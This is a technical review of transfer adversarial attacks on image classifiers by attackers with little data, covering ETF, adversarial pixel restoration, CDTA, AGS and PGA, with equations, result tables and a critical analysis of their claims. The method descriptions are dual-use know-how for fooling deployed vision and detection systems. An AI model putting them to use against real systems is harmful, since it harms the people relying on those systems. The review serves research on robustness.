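The surrogate's shallow layers still differ somewhat from the victim's. Sun and colleagues tried to allow for this with the Error TransFormer (ETF), which treats a difference in weights as if it were a difference in the image. ETF is unrelated to the transformer networks used in language models.

Write w₁ for the weights of the surrogate's first layer, and g for everything that the remaining shallow layers do. The shallow features are then g(w₁x). Now suppose that the victim's first-layer weights equal w₁ + w₁A for some matrix A, and that its other shallow layers are the same as the surrogate's. Then:

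$$g\left((w_1 + w_1 A)\,x\right) = g\left(w_1 (x + Ax)\right)$$

The left side gives the victim's features for the picture x, and the right side gives the surrogate's features for a different picture, x + Ax. The two sides differ only in where the brackets are. Petzka, Kamp and colleagues (2020) had used the same identity in *Relative Flatness and Generalization* to explain why networks whose loss barely changes when their weights change tend to do well on new data.

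For example, a picture might have two pixel values, x = (4, 2), with first-layer weights of (2, 1) in the surrogate and (3, 1) in the victim. The victim's first layer outputs 3 × 4 + 1 × 2 = 14 for x. If A is the matrix with 0.5 in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere, adding (2, 1)A = (1, 0) to the surrogate's weights gives the victim's. The altered picture is x + Ax = (4, 2) + (2, 0) = (6, 2). The surrogate's first layer outputs 2 × 6 + 1 × 2 = 14 for it, the same as the victim's output for x.

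A no-box attacker doesn't know A and so can't work out Ax. But if the two sets of weights are similar, Ax should be small. ETF therefore considers all changes up to some size τ, to the attacked picture and to the guide, and prepares for the worst of them:

$$x^{adv} = \arg\min_{\|x'-x\| \le \epsilon} \; \max_{\|\Delta_s\| \le \tau,\, \|\Delta_g\| \le \tau} d\left(\varphi(x_g + \Delta_g; w), \varphi(x' + \Delta_s; w)\right)$$

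The attacker alternates between two steps. The inner step finds the changes Δ_s and Δ_g that drive the features of the two pictures furthest apart. The outer step adjusts x′ to bring the features closer together despite those changes. At the end the attacker discards Δ_s and Δ_g and keeps x′, which should resemble the guide in the surrogate's first layer and in every first layer that differs from it by a small enough A.

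### Does a suitable matrix exist?

The derivation requires a matrix A that turns the surrogate's first layer into the victim's. In an appendix, Sun and colleagues admit that the two sets of weights usually have different dimensions. The first filters of a ResNet, for example, cover 7 × 7 pixels and those of VGG-19 cover 3 × 3, so one set cannot be subtracted from the other. They therefore approximate one of the matrices so that the dimensions agree, and then choose the A that leaves the smallest difference. They assume that this remaining difference is negligible, which is most of what one would want the derivation to establish.

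For one small patch of a picture, a suitable A is easy to find once the dimensions agree. The first layer of a ResNet-18 has 64 filters, each with 7 × 7 × 3 = 147 weights. If no filter is a linear combination of the others, some A will turn them into any other 64 filters of the same size. But a convolutional layer applies its filters to many overlapping patches. The identity changes each patch separately, and a pixel that lies in several patches may need a different value in each. So in general, no single altered picture reproduces the victim's first layer everywhere.

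Even if A exists, it may be so large that Ax exceeds τ, in which case the real victim falls outside the worst case ETF covers. The identity also holds only for the first layer, while the features under attack have usually passed through several.

An experiment in the appendix indirectly tests whether changing the surrogate's weights is interchangeable with changing the pictures. Its inner step changed the weights directly instead of the pictures. If the two kinds of change were interchangeable, this should have worked about as well as ETF. But it left victim accuracy at 29.81%, compared with 17.37% for ETF, and was less effective than even the shallow attack with no correction (26.69%). Sun and colleagues explain that an attacker has a guide image to show which features to aim for, but no "guide model" to show which weights to aim for. This may be right, but it means that ETF's success depends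 on more than this equivalence.

In the other experiment, they applied the correction to further layers as well as the first. Mean victim accuracy fell only from 17.37% to 16.95%, and it rose for two of the seven victims. They suspect that errors accumulate with depth. Still, if ETF worked by closing the gap between surrogate and victim, closing more of the gap should help more.

The identity is probably better seen as the idea that led to ETF than as the reason it works. A simpler explanation is that the worst-case changes keep the perturbation from relying on fine details of one surrogate, much as randomly altering training pictures keeps a classifier from relying on their fine details. This effect would improve transfer whether or not a suitable A exists, and the published experiments fit this explanation at least as well as the one based on the identity.

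### Results with 1,000 images

For their main experiment, Sun and colleagues simplified a ResNet-18 to reduce over-fitting, using one block in each of its four stages instead of two. They trained it for 500 passes over 1,000 images from ImageNet's validation set, which they describe as one per category, with new random alterations on each pass. That comes to about 4,000 updates for a surrogate that can be used on any number of pictures, whereas the auto-encoder method may need 15,000 updates for a single picture.

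The surrogate labelled 96.38% of its training images correctly but only 2.36% of new ones. Random guessing among 1,000 classes would get 0.1% right, so the surrogate had learned something, but not enough to be a useful classifier.

The victims were seven of the eight networks from the 2020 study, without PNASNet. On average, they classified 66.99% of the clean pictures correctly. The table shows their accuracy at ε = 0.1, averaged over the networks and five trials. It includes PGD and three variants that often help perturbations transfer. The first adds momentum, which carries over part of the direction of earlier steps. The second randomly resizes the picture, and the third applies a correction that makes the perturbation less sensitive to small shifts.

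| Steps computed with | Whole network | Shallow layers | Shallow layers with ETF |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 50.31% | 26.69% | 17.37% |
| Momentum | 40.69% | 26.17% | 18.72% |
| Random resizing | 44.15% | 25.67% | 17.68% |
| Shift correction | 49.03% | 24.81% | 17.38% |

With PGD, attacking the whole network removed 24.9% of the victims' correct answers. Attacking only the shallow layers removed 60.2%, and adding ETF raised this to 74.1%. The three attacks ranked in the same order on each of the seven victims. The choice of variant changed the result by almost 10 points for the whole network, but by less than 2 points for the shallow layers, with or without ETF.

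The standard deviations of the PGD averages were about half a point, far smaller than the gaps between the columns, but they only reflect variation between runs with different random seeds. When the researchers attacked 5,000 pictures instead of 1,000, the whole-network result rose from 50.31% to 56.06%, a change of more than ten times its standard deviation. On the larger set, the shallow attack left 23.19% and ETF left 16.31%, so the ranking held and the benefit of avoiding the deep layers grew.

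SENet's accuracy on clean pictures was oddly low at 51.28%, by far the lowest of the seven victims. In the 2020 study it was 90.14%, the second highest of eight. The two studies used different pictures, but that does not easily explain why only SENet fell so far. A different version of the network or a mistake in preparing its inputs seems more likely. The anomaly has little effect on the overall results. Without SENet, the three PGD averages are 54.05%, 28.95% and 19.11%, from a clean accuracy of 69.60%.

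The cause of each improvement is harder to identify. Attacking the shallow layers instead of the whole network also changes the goal, from moving away from the correct label to moving towards a guide image. ETF adds the min–max problem, but it also replaces the Euclidean distance that the plain shallow attack used for d with a contrastive loss, which rewards similarity to some examples and dissimilarity to others. Some of the 9.32-point difference between these two attacks may therefore come from the loss rather than the min–max problem.

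Attacking the shallow layers also worked better than attacking the whole network under other conditions. With ε halved to 0.05, victim accuracy was 58.80% for the whole network, 47.58% for the shallow layers and 42.61% with ETF. All three attacks were much weaker than at 0.1, and ETF removed 36.4% of the correct answers, about half its earlier share. With a limit on the total size of the perturbation instead of the change to each pixel, the accuracies were 40.38%, 30.55% and 25.58%, in the same order. On CIFAR-10, where victim accuracy was 93.74% before the attacks, they were 53.64%, 27.30% and 22.38%.

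The surrogate's architecture made some difference. Under ETF, victim accuracy was 17.37% with a ResNet-18 surrogate, 19.53% with a VGG-11 and 23.61% with an SENet. Randomly altering the training images mattered far more. Without the alterations, victim accuracy under ETF was 35.50%, about twice as high, and skipping them weakened the attack more than skipping ETF did. The effect of the alterations agrees well with what Asano and colleagues found about learning from one photograph, and it is the study's best evidence that the attack depends on the quality of the shallow features.

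### Which layer to attack

To test the role of depth more directly, Sun and colleagues applied ETF to different layers of the same ResNet-18, from the pooling layer near the input to the fully connected layer that produces the class scores. Using the first block was enough for a strong attack. Including later blocks did not improve it, and perturbations computed on the final layer transferred much worse.

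This supports the shallow-layer argument better than the main comparison does, because only the layer changes. It also differs from what Huang and colleagues found for fully trained surrogates, where a late-middle layer usually worked best. Both results fit the older hypothesis that one should attack the last layer that networks still have in common, which is deep in the network after training on a million images and near the front after training on a thousand.

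How the attacker disturbs the inner layers seems to matter less. On this surrogate, the intermediate level attack left victim accuracy at 24.63%, the method of Inkawhich and colleagues left it at 26.81%, and the plain shallow attacks in the table left it between 24.81% and 26.69%. These two older attacks and four quite different ways of computing the steps ended up within about two points of each other, and only ETF did clearly better.

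### Why the classifiers of 2020 failed

Li and colleagues had blamed over-fitting for the failure of their small classifiers. The classifier that Sun and colleagues trained also over-fitted severely, but its first layers still produced perturbations that removed 60.2% without ETF. Over-fitting mainly spoils the deeper layers, which an attack on the class scores also has to go through.

The two studies are not directly comparable, since one used twenty images from two classes and the other used 1,000 images from 1,000 classes. The whole-network attack removed 7.2% of the correct answers with the smaller training set and 24.9% with the larger one, which gives a rough idea of how much the extra data helped. The further rise from 24.9% to 60.2% needed no new data, because both attacks used the surrogate trained on the same 1,000 images. The victims' accuracies and the attack settings differed,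 so these figures only approximately separate the effect of the extra data from the effect of changing the attack.

ETF also had some effect with surrogates trained on ten images or even two, so a thousand images are not strictly necessary. But the shallow layers of the 2020 classifiers may have been poor too, since telling washers from frogs in twenty pictures requires few kinds of edge or texture. The test with TAP cannot show whether they were, because it did not attack the shallow layers separately. Attacking only those layers in the same twenty-image classifiers would settle the question.

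## Self-supervised surrogates trained on unlabelled images

The rotation and jigsaw surrogates of 2020 learned without labels, but attacking them still required labels because the attack loss needed images from another class. They also performed clearly worse than the prototypical surrogates, which were trained with labels. Four later methods use no labels in either the training or the attack. Counterintuitively, three of them also train the surrogate to withstand small adversarial perturbations.

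### Restoring pictures perturbed to defeat the network

*Adversarial Pixel Restoration as a Pretext Task for Transferable Perturbations*, by Malik, Kunhimon and colleagues, keeps the auto-encoder design of 2020 and the limit of twenty images per surrogate. An auto-encoder has far more parameters than twenty images can constrain, so it soon learns to copy its input to its output. Rotating or shuffling the input makes this harder. Their method also perturbs the input in the way that most increases the restoration error, then trains the network to output the clean image. Copying the input no longer works, because the network would copy the perturbation too.

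Every training iteration has two steps. Let F be the auto-encoder, T the rotation or shuffle, and x the clean picture. The first step looks for a picture x′ that the network restores as badly as possible, with no pixel value more than ε away from the original:

$$\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \left\| F(T(x')) - x \right\|_2$$

The researchers take a single sign step for this, as in FGSM, and set ε to only 2/255. The second step adjusts the network's parameters to lower the sum of three errors:

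$$L_{\min} = \left\| F(T(x')) - x \right\|_2 + \left\| F(T(x)) - x \right\|_2 + \lambda \left\| F^n(T(x')) - F^n(T(x)) \right\|_2$$

The network has to restore the clean image from both the perturbed copy and an unperturbed one. The last term aligns features by encouraging Fⁿ, the output of a layer in the encoder, to be the same for both copies. Without this term, the decoder could remove part of the perturbation, and the encoder's code would stay sensitive to it. The weight λ was 1.

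The attack then maximises the same restoration error as the first training step, now with a limit of 0.1, so it needs neither labels nor pictures of another class. Turning the output into any blur far from the original increases this error, whereas the 2020 attack gained nothing from a blur equally far from the washer and the frog.

### Results against the auto-encoders of 2020

Malik and colleagues used the same 5,000 images and seven of the same eight victim models as Li and colleagues, leaving out PNASNet, which had been the hardest to fool. They added four vision transformers, which split an image into patches and relate each patch to the others. The table gives mean victim accuracy at ε = 0.1.

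| Training task | Convolutional victims, 2020 training | Convolutional victims, adversarial restoration | Transformers, 2020 training | Transformers, adversarial restoration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw, no labels | 43.71% | 24.81% | 51.61% | 43.37% |
| Rotation, no labels | 43.27% | 26.87% | 51.57% | 41.08% |
| Prototypical, with labels | 29.29% | 22.84% | 41.23% | 36.94% |

The new jigsaw surrogates beat the labelled prototypical surrogates of 2020 on all seven convolutional victim models. These models averaged 87.15% accuracy on clean images in the 2020 study, so the jigsaw attack removed 71.5% of their correct answers, compared with 66.4% for the prototypical surrogates.

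That lead shrank to about two points at ε = 0.08 (39.14% against 41.05%), and on the transformers the new jigsaw surrogates were two points behind the old prototypes. Unlabelled training seems to have caught up with the labelled training of 2020 rather than overtaken it. The effect also varied between transformers. Adversarial restoration with the jigsaw task took another 18.6 points off the accuracy of the smallest one, ViT-T, but only 1.8 points off DeiT-T.

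In the two unlabelled rows, the attack changed along with the training, so the effect of adversarial training can't be isolated. The baseline figures come from the original study, whose attack loss used negative prototypes. The prototypical row keeps that attack, so its drops in victim accuracy, 6.45 points on the convolutional networks and 4.29 on the transformers, are safer estimates of the effect. Adversarial training may well have helped the unlabelled surrogates more, since they had more room to improve, but some of their gains of 16 to 19 points could be due to the simpler attack loss.

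Removing the feature alignment term weakened the attack slightly, raising victim accuracy from 24.81% to 27.13% for jigsaw, from 26.87% to 29.62% for rotation and from 22.84% to 23.98% for prototypes. The gains printed beside these figures in the paper do not match the differences between them. The differences are within the spread that Li and colleagues saw between repeated runs, although all three are in the same direction.

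The method roughly triples the work in each iteration, which needs a gradient to perturb the picture and then another pass over both the clean and the perturbed copy. The attacker also still has to train a new auto-encoder for every twenty pictures. Longer training improved the new surrogates but not the old ones.

Malik and colleagues also trained a single auto-encoder on 40,000 unlabelled photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, and used it to attack any picture. With the rotation task, victim accuracy fell to 23.31%, about 3.6 points lower than with the twenty-image surrogates. With the jigsaw task, it was 31.28%, or 6.5 points higher. These differences are surprisingly small given that the COCO surrogate trained on 2,000 times as many pictures. One likely reason is that a twenty-image surrogate's training set includes the picture it will be used to attack, while the COCO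 surrogate's does not.

The attack loss does not involve classes, so it can also target systems that do more than classify. Perturbations from the COCO surrogates lowered the score of DETR, which finds and names the objects in a scene, from 39.7 to about 14.5 on a scale where 100 is perfect. The score of DINO, which tracks objects through a video, fell less, from 61.8 to 48.9 with rotation and 46.6 with the jigsaw.

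### Matching two views of one picture

The next two methods drop restoration altogether. They belong to contrastive learning, in which a network learns to give similar outputs for altered versions of the same picture. SimSiam, a widely used method of this kind, makes two random variants of a picture, called views, by cropping, flipping, blurring or recolouring it. Let y₁ and y₂ be the network's outputs for the two views. A small extra network, the predictor, turns them into z₁ and z₂. Training maximises:

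$$\frac{1}{2}\left[\cos\left(z_1, \mathrm{const}(y_2)\right) + \cos\left(z_2, \mathrm{const}(y_1)\right)\right]$$

Here cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. "Const" means training treats that output as fixed and adjusts only the other output. Many contrastive methods also push the outputs for different pictures apart, but SimSiam does not.

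Li, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *CDTA*, a cross-domain transfer attack, found that unmodified SimSiam makes a poor surrogate. They trained a ResNet-50 on all of ImageNet without labels, which is far more data than the few thousand images used for a small surrogate. For the victims, they trained four network designs from scratch on each of four other collections (comic books, flowers, birds and food), giving sixteen in total. The attacker had no picture from the victim's domain apart from the one under attack. Li and colleagues (2020) had instead used very few pictures, all from the victim's domain, a setting that *CDTA* calls "relaxed".

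The attack tries to change the features at several depths at once. With h_l for the output of layer l, h for the final output and δ for the perturbation, it maximises:

$$\sum_{l} \frac{\left\| h_l(x+\delta) - h_l(x) \right\|_2}{\left\| h_l(x) \right\|_2} - \cos\left(h(x), h(x+\delta)\right)$$

Dividing by the size of the original features stops a layer with large outputs from dominating the sum. The attack takes 30 steps at ε = 16. It randomly crops or resizes the picture before each step and blurs each step to suppress fine noise. The table gives the mean success rate against four victim models per collection for three ways of training the ResNet-50.

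| Surrogate training | Comics | Flowers | Birds | Food | All 16 victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With labels | 67% | 11% | 65% | 79% | 56% |
| Plain SimSiam | 26% | 7% | 18% | 41% | 23% |
| SimSiam with the *CDTA* changes | 84% | 28% | 82% | 94% | 72% |

Plain SimSiam did less than half as well as training with labels, so dropping labels does not by itself make a surrogate more general. Li, Wu and colleagues reversed this result with two changes. They stopped using alterations that strongly affect colour, such as turning a picture grey, and they removed each picture's finest detail before passing it to the network during training. They think plain SimSiam leaves a network with the wrong balance between shape and texture. This makes sense for the grey pictures, because a network that learns to treat a picture and its grey copy alike learns to ignore colour, so an attack on it would not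 target the colour features a victim may use. But they made both changes together, so it is not clear which one mattered.

Contrastive training can also include adversarial perturbations. *AGS* ("affordable and generalizable substitute"; Wang, Guo and Wang, 2024) trains a surrogate from scratch on unlabelled images from outside the victim's domain. It adds a slightly perturbed copy of each image as a third view, which has to match the two ordinary ones. It also trains the network to keep its output for the perturbed copy stable under alterations of different strengths. Wang and colleagues report attacks as good as or better than those from models pretrained on the full ImageNet training set, against victims that included vision transformers, classifiers hardened against attacks, and systems for detecting and outlining objects. In a later comparison in *PGA* using 4,000 images, AGS did best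 among the older methods that optimise each image separately.

### Feature collapse on small data

Peng and colleagues set a smaller and more clearly defined limit on the attacker's resources. In their "prior-free generative attack" (*PGA*), the attacker has 4,000 unlabelled images and no ready-made model. The attacker trains a ResNet-18 from scratch on these images as the surrogate, then trains a second network to produce the perturbations.

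Training SimSiam on so few images leads to feature collapse. Suppose a network describes each picture with two numbers. A healthy network might output (1, 0) for every view of a washer and (0, 1) for every view of a frog, while a collapsed network outputs (1, 0) for every picture. Both networks get a perfect score from SimSiam, which only checks whether two views of the same picture match. But the collapsed network is useless to the attacker because no change to a picture affects its output, so its gradient is zero everywhere.

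Keeping one side of the comparison constant normally keeps SimSiam from reaching this solution. With 4,000 pictures, *PGA* reports a milder form of the problem, in which different pictures have very similar features. The gradient maps, which show where changing a picture would affect its features, then become blurred and give the second network little guidance.

The remedy has the long name of Curriculum-Guided Micro-Robust Optimization. It begins with more views of each picture. Besides SimSiam's two large crops, the network sees several small ones, and training rewards agreement among them. Let L_cle be the average SimSiam loss over all these pairs. The method then perturbs one of the large views, x^{g₁}, with a single step that raises this loss:

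$$\tilde{x}^{g_1} = \mathrm{Proj}_{[0,1]}\left(x^{g_1} + \tau \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_{x^{g_1}} L_{\mathrm{cle}}\right)\right)$$

Proj keeps the pixel values in the valid range. A further loss trains the network to match the perturbed view with the other views. The step size τ never exceeds 0.01, or about 2.5 on the 0 to 255 scale.

The surrogate trains for 500 passes over the 4,000 images, with perturbations added gradually after pass 200. Adding them earlier would risk collapse, because the easiest way for a network to become robust is to give the same output for every image, which no perturbation can change. By pass 200 the network already has useful features that the perturbations can refine. *PGA* also found that this schedule brought the distribution of the surrogate's middle-layer features closer to that of an ordinary pretrained network.

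### A generator that attacks any picture in one pass

All the attacks described so far run many gradient steps for each picture. Peng and colleagues instead train a generator, a network that takes a clean picture and outputs an altered one. The attacker freezes the surrogate and uses it only to grade the generator's work. For a generator G, the adversarial picture is:

$$x^{adv} = \mathrm{Proj}_{[0,1]}\left(x + \mathrm{Clip}_{[-\epsilon,\epsilon]}\left(G(x) - x\right)\right)$$

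The clipping enforces the perturbation limit, which was 16 on the 0 to 255 scale in the experiments. The basic training loss comes from the same family as *Beyond ImageNet Attack* (2022), which trained a generator to disrupt low-level features for an attacker who knows only ImageNet. The generator minimises the cosine similarity between the surrogate's features for the clean and the altered picture at some layer j:

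$$L_{\mathrm{ori}} = \cos\left(f_s^j(x^{adv}), f_s^j(x)\right)$$

With a weak surrogate, a generator can lower this number by scrambling a few patches and leaving most of the picture alone. If the victim looks elsewhere, the attack fails. Peng and colleagues therefore cut the picture into K equal regions and add the average similarity within each region:

$$L_{\mathrm{reg}} = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \cos\left(f_s^j(x_k^{adv}), f_s^j(x_k)\right)$$

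Suppose K is 4 and the generator destroys the features in only one quarter of the picture. The four similarities might then be 0, 1, 1 and 1, which average 0.75. To make the average much lower, the generator has to disrupt the features in the other quarters too.

A third term keeps the regions consistent. For each region, the method computes a Gram matrix, a table of how strongly each pair of features occurs together, regardless of where in the region, which describes texture well. The term penalises differences between the regions' matrices, which pushes the generator towards one coherent texture across the whole picture instead of four unrelated patches.

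The generator trains for ten passes over the same 4,000 images. After that, attacking a new picture takes one forward pass through the generator, with no further training or optimisation. *PGA* reports that this is more than 100 times faster than the earlier small-data attacks, not counting training. That is believable, given that the auto-encoder attack of 2020 needed 300 gradient steps per picture even after its surrogate was ready. Most of the computation now goes into training the surrogate, which takes 500 passes over the images. Because this training is done only once, the method saves little time on a single photograph but a great deal on a million.

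### What each part of PGA contributes

The victim models were fourteen ImageNet classifiers. Nine were convolutional networks, and the other five were vision transformers or multilayer perceptrons, which are simpler networks without convolutions. The table gives mean success rates with each part of the method switched on or off. With its own surrogate training off, the method trains the surrogate with plain SimSiam, and with the regional losses off, it trains the generator as in *Beyond ImageNet Attack*.

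| *PGA*'s surrogate training | Regional losses | Convolutional victims | Transformers and perceptrons |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 54.18% | 32.95% |
| Yes | No | 65.44% | 43.31% |
| No | Yes | 62.11% | 39.36% |
| Yes | Yes | 71.39% | 47.50% |

Better surrogate training added 11.26 points on the convolutional victim models, and the regional losses added 7.93. Together they added 17.21, slightly less than the sum of their separate gains, so they solve mostly separate problems.

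A generator trained against plain SimSiam features from 4,000 images fools the victims 54.18% of the time (top row), so those features cannot have collapsed completely. Plain SimSiam looked much worse in *CDTA*, even with 1.2 million images. *CDTA* used a different attack and victims from other domains, so the poor result there is probably not a fixed property of SimSiam.

Other standard methods of self-supervised training did no better. With the same generator training, *PGA* reports 51.78% for SimCLR and 53.50% for VICReg, both of which explicitly keep outputs apart. Switching among the three standard methods therefore mattered far less than adding Peng and colleagues' own training. It is less certain that the perturbations caused the improvement, because the 11.26 points also include the effect of the small crops. Asano and colleagues had found rescaled crops to be by far the most useful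 way to get features from a single photograph, and the crops may account for much of the improvement here too.

The regional losses worked best with four regions. One region gave 65.44%, the same as without these losses, because a single region is the whole picture, with no other region to be consistent with. Two regions gave 68.96% and nine gave 67.52%. On the transformers and perceptrons, nine regions did slightly worse than one (42.29% against 43.31%), perhaps because a ninth of a picture often contains no recognisable part of an object. The weights of the regional and consistency terms mattered less. When Peng and colleagues varied either weight from 0.25 to 1.75 times its default, the convolutional average stayed between 67.05% and 70.51%.

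The success rates behind these averages differ widely between victims. In a run with only 2,000 images, the attack fooled VGG-16 94% of the time, SENet 29% and the transformer Swin-B 16%.

### The best layer is not the first

Sun and colleagues had concluded that the first block of a small classifier was enough for a strong attack, but *PGA* points to a deeper layer. A ResNet-18 has one convolution, then a max-pooling layer that shrinks the result by keeping the largest values, then four stages of two blocks each. Peng and colleagues trained generators against the features at five depths.

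| Layer under attack | Convolutional victims | Transformers and perceptrons |
|---|---|---|
| Max-pooling | 39.00% | 21.61% |
| First stage | 58.51% | 33.31% |
| Second stage | 71.39% | 47.50% |
| Third stage | 66.17% | 43.12% |
| Fourth stage | 65.35% | 42.40% |

The second stage beat the first by almost 13 points and the max-pooling layer by more than 32. Even the last stage did better than the first, so the claim that shallow layers suffice does not hold for every small surrogate.

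Training may be part of the reason. Sun and colleagues' classifier had memorised the labels of its 1,000 images, which mostly harms the deeper layers. Peng and colleagues' surrogate had four times as many images and no labels to memorise, and it was trained to give the same output for many different crops of each picture. Its deeper layers were probably more like those of the victim models. This would fit the old advice to attack the last layer that two networks share.

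The attacks also differ. Sun and colleagues' guide image gave even the shallow features a specific target, whereas Peng and colleagues' generator only has to move features away from the originals. At the max-pooling layer, one convolution deep, it can probably do that with fine noise that later layers average out. Shallow layers may be usable only with a guide image, in which case the two results do not really conflict. A generator also has to find one rule that works for all pictures, which is harder than adjusting each picture separately, and Peng and colleagues' perturbation limit was 16 instead of 25.5. With so many differences, an attacker with another surrogate cannot tell from either study which layer to choose.

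### Why a slightly robust surrogate helps

Adversarial Pixel Restoration, AGS and PGA all train the surrogate on slightly perturbed images. One might expect this training to make the surrogate less useful for computing perturbations, since they affect it less.

The most direct test uses networks trained on far more data. *Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, 2025) trained 36 network designs on ImageNet pictures perturbed by at most 2/255 and compared them with ordinary versions of the same designs. Its transfer test used four small designs as surrogates and eight larger ones as victims, each in a robust and an ordinary version. It computed perturbations on 2,000 pictures at ε = 16. The table gives mean victim accuracy.

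| Surrogate | Ordinary victims | Robust victims |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.88% | 48.09% |
| Robust | 26.58% | 13.16% |

Robust surrogates did better against both kinds of victim, by 35 points against robust victims and 6.3 points against ordinary ones, which the small-data studies mostly attack. The 6.3-point advantage is close to the 6.45 points in the prototypical comparison, although the surrogates and attacks had little else in common.

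An ordinary surrogate could still work well if the victim was a larger version of the same design. For example, perturbations from a DenseNet-121 without robust training transferred strongly to DenseNet-201. An attacker who doesn't know the victim's design can't count on such a match, so they have more reason to use a robust surrogate.

The amount of robustness matters too. Malik and colleagues trained their twenty-image auto-encoders with three perturbation limits and measured victim accuracy each time.

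| Limit during training | Rotation | Jigsaw | Prototypical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 26.87% | 24.81% | 22.84% |
| 4/255 | 27.86% | 27.77% | 22.30% |
| 8/255 | 34.01% | 35.94% | 24.04% |

The unlabelled surrogates did best with the smallest perturbation limit and 7 to 11 points worse with the largest. The limit made little difference to the labelled surrogates. Taking several attack steps per training iteration, which also makes the surrogate more robust, did not help and often made the results much worse. The researchers' explanation is that if the loss becomes too smooth around each image, the attacker can no longer raise the restoration error by much. Peng and colleagues settled on a maximum of about 2.5/255, and Awad and colleagues on 2/255, so all three studies used nearly the same small limit. *PGA* also reports that its surrogate training is sensitive to how strong the perturbations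 are and when they begin.

To explain why robustness helps, Awad and colleagues looked at which pixels contributed most to a network's answer. In a picture of an ostrich, the robust DenseNet-121 relied on the head, body and legs, while the ordinary one relied on patches of feathers and background. They argue that robust networks learn meaningful features that other networks share, so disturbing these features fools many networks at once.

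This may be true of networks trained on a million photographs, though a few example pictures are weak evidence for it. It can't be the whole explanation for an auto-encoder trained on ten pictures of ostriches and ten of washers, or for the success of attacks on edges and textures alone. A weaker explanation covers both cases. Training on perturbed pictures discourages a network from relying on details so fine that a change of 2/255 can erase them, and those are the details that two networks trained on different pictures are least likely to share. The features that remain could be legs in a large network and coarse textures in a small one, and in either case a victim is more likely to use them too.

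## How many images, with what labels, from where

The self-supervised methods changed the training, the attack and the images together, so it is hard to tell from comparisons with older methods how much the images matter. Several groups have also kept one method fixed and changed only the images. In these tests, "little data" can mean four things: few images, no labels, images from a different domain than the victim's, or a training set that does not include the image being attacked.

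### The number of images

Sun and colleagues ran the fullest test of how the number of images affects the attack. They trained their small classifier on 2 to 10,000 random images from ImageNet's validation set and attacked its shallow layers with ETF. The victim models' accuracy on clean images was 66.99%.

| Training images | Victim accuracy | Correct answers removed | Fall in accuracy per doubling since the row above |
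|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 39.36% | 41.2% | – |
| 10 | 29.89% | 55.4% | 4.1 points |
| 50 | 25.36% | 62.1% | 2.0 points |
| 100 | 23.23% | 65.3% | 2.1 points |
| 500 | 19.66% | 70.7% | 1.5 points |
| 1,000 | 17.37% | 74.1% | 2.3 points |
| 5,000 | 15.83% | 76.4% | 0.7 points |
| 10,000 | 14.24% | 78.7% | 1.6 points |

Attacks from a surrogate trained on two images lowered victim accuracy by 27.6 points, and increasing the training set to 10,000 images lowered it by only another 25.1. Between 2 and 10 images, each extra image lowered accuracy by more than a point. Between 5,000 and 10,000, it took over 3,000 extra images to lower it by one point. An attacker with ten images therefore has good reason to collect a few hundred more, but little reason to go beyond 5,000.

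The curve starts at two images, so it doesn't show how well an untrained surrogate would do. Some of the first 27.6 points may come from the network's design and the size of the perturbation rather than from what the network learned. The slope may also partly reflect the number of training updates. The standard setting was 500 passes over the images in batches of 128. If Sun and colleagues kept this setting for every training set size, the two-image surrogate had 500 updates and the 10,000-image surrogate had almost 40,000.

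Altering the training images well can matter more than having many of them. Sun and colleagues found that a surrogate trained on 1,000 images without random alterations did worse than one trained on ten images with random alterations.

The number of images had a less uniform effect on the auto-encoders of 2020. Li and colleagues reduced the training set from twenty images to ten and then to two, and all their training tasks still gave reasonably strong attacks. The prototypical surrogates improved with more images, even beyond twenty, while the rotation and jigsaw surrogates seemed to do slightly better with fewer.

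The prototypical result follows from how the task works. With two images, one of a washer and one of a frog, each image is its own class's prototype, so training the network to turn every image into its class prototype is the same as training it to copy its input. Extra decoders don't help, because they all get the same two targets. The task differs from plain copying only when a class has at least two images.

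Li and colleagues explain the rotation and jigsaw results by arguing that training on fewer images converges sooner, within the fixed limit of 15,000 iterations. If so, longer training should help the larger sets. Malik and colleagues found that longer training did not help the old surrogates, although it is unclear from their description whether they tested this with two images or twenty. Another possibility is that a surrogate trained on two images can specialise in the one under attack, which makes up half of its training set instead of a twentieth.

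Malik and colleagues trained their own surrogates to restore perturbed pictures, and these improved with more images. Using more images per surrogate also saves work, because an attacker with many pictures to alter needs only a tenth as many auto-encoders with twenty images each as with two.

The generator attack in *PGA* was weaker with 2,000 ImageNet images than with 4,000. Its success rate fell from 71.39% to 67.59% on the convolutional victims and from 47.50% to 42.51% on the transformers and perceptrons. Peng and colleagues doubled the number of passes over the data in the smaller run, so both surrogates had the same number of updates and the difference can't come from shorter training.

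With 2,000 images, their method's lead over older ones was smaller but still large, although they conclude that the lead does not depend on the volume of data. When the data were halved, their method lost 3.8 points on the convolutional victims, while the older generator training from *Beyond ImageNet Attack* lost 1.4. This is probably because their method attacks a deeper layer of a better-trained surrogate, and deeper layers need more images to learn useful features.

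### Labels

Sun and colleagues also trained their surrogate on 1,000 images without labels, using a form of contrastive learning that pushes the outputs for different pictures apart. Victim accuracy under ETF was 18.08%, compared with 17.37% for the surrogate trained with labels. The attack was slightly weaker with a surrogate trained to recognise rotations, at 20.16%, so the choice of unlabelled task mattered more than the labels did.

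This is a weak test of how much labels help. With one image per category, a label only distinguishes its image from the other 999, which contrastive learning also does. Labels become more useful when several images share one, because the network can then learn, for example, what ten different washers have in common.

The attack itself also needs a guide image from a different class than the image being attacked. With 1,000 classes, almost any randomly chosen picture will do. An attacker with unlabelled pictures from only two classes would pick a guide from the same class about half the time.

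The auto-encoders are a better test in this respect because their twenty images came from two classes, with ten images from each. The table compares attacks from the best labelled and unlabelled surrogates of each kind on the same seven victim designs at ε = 0.1.

| Surrogate | Images | Victim accuracy, with labels | Victim accuracy, without labels | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-encoders of 2020 | 20 | 29.29% | 43.27% | 14.0 points |
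| Auto-encoders trained by adversarial restoration | 20 | 22.84% | 24.81% | 2.0 points |
| Small classifier with ETF | 1,000 | 17.37% | 18.08% | 0.7 points |

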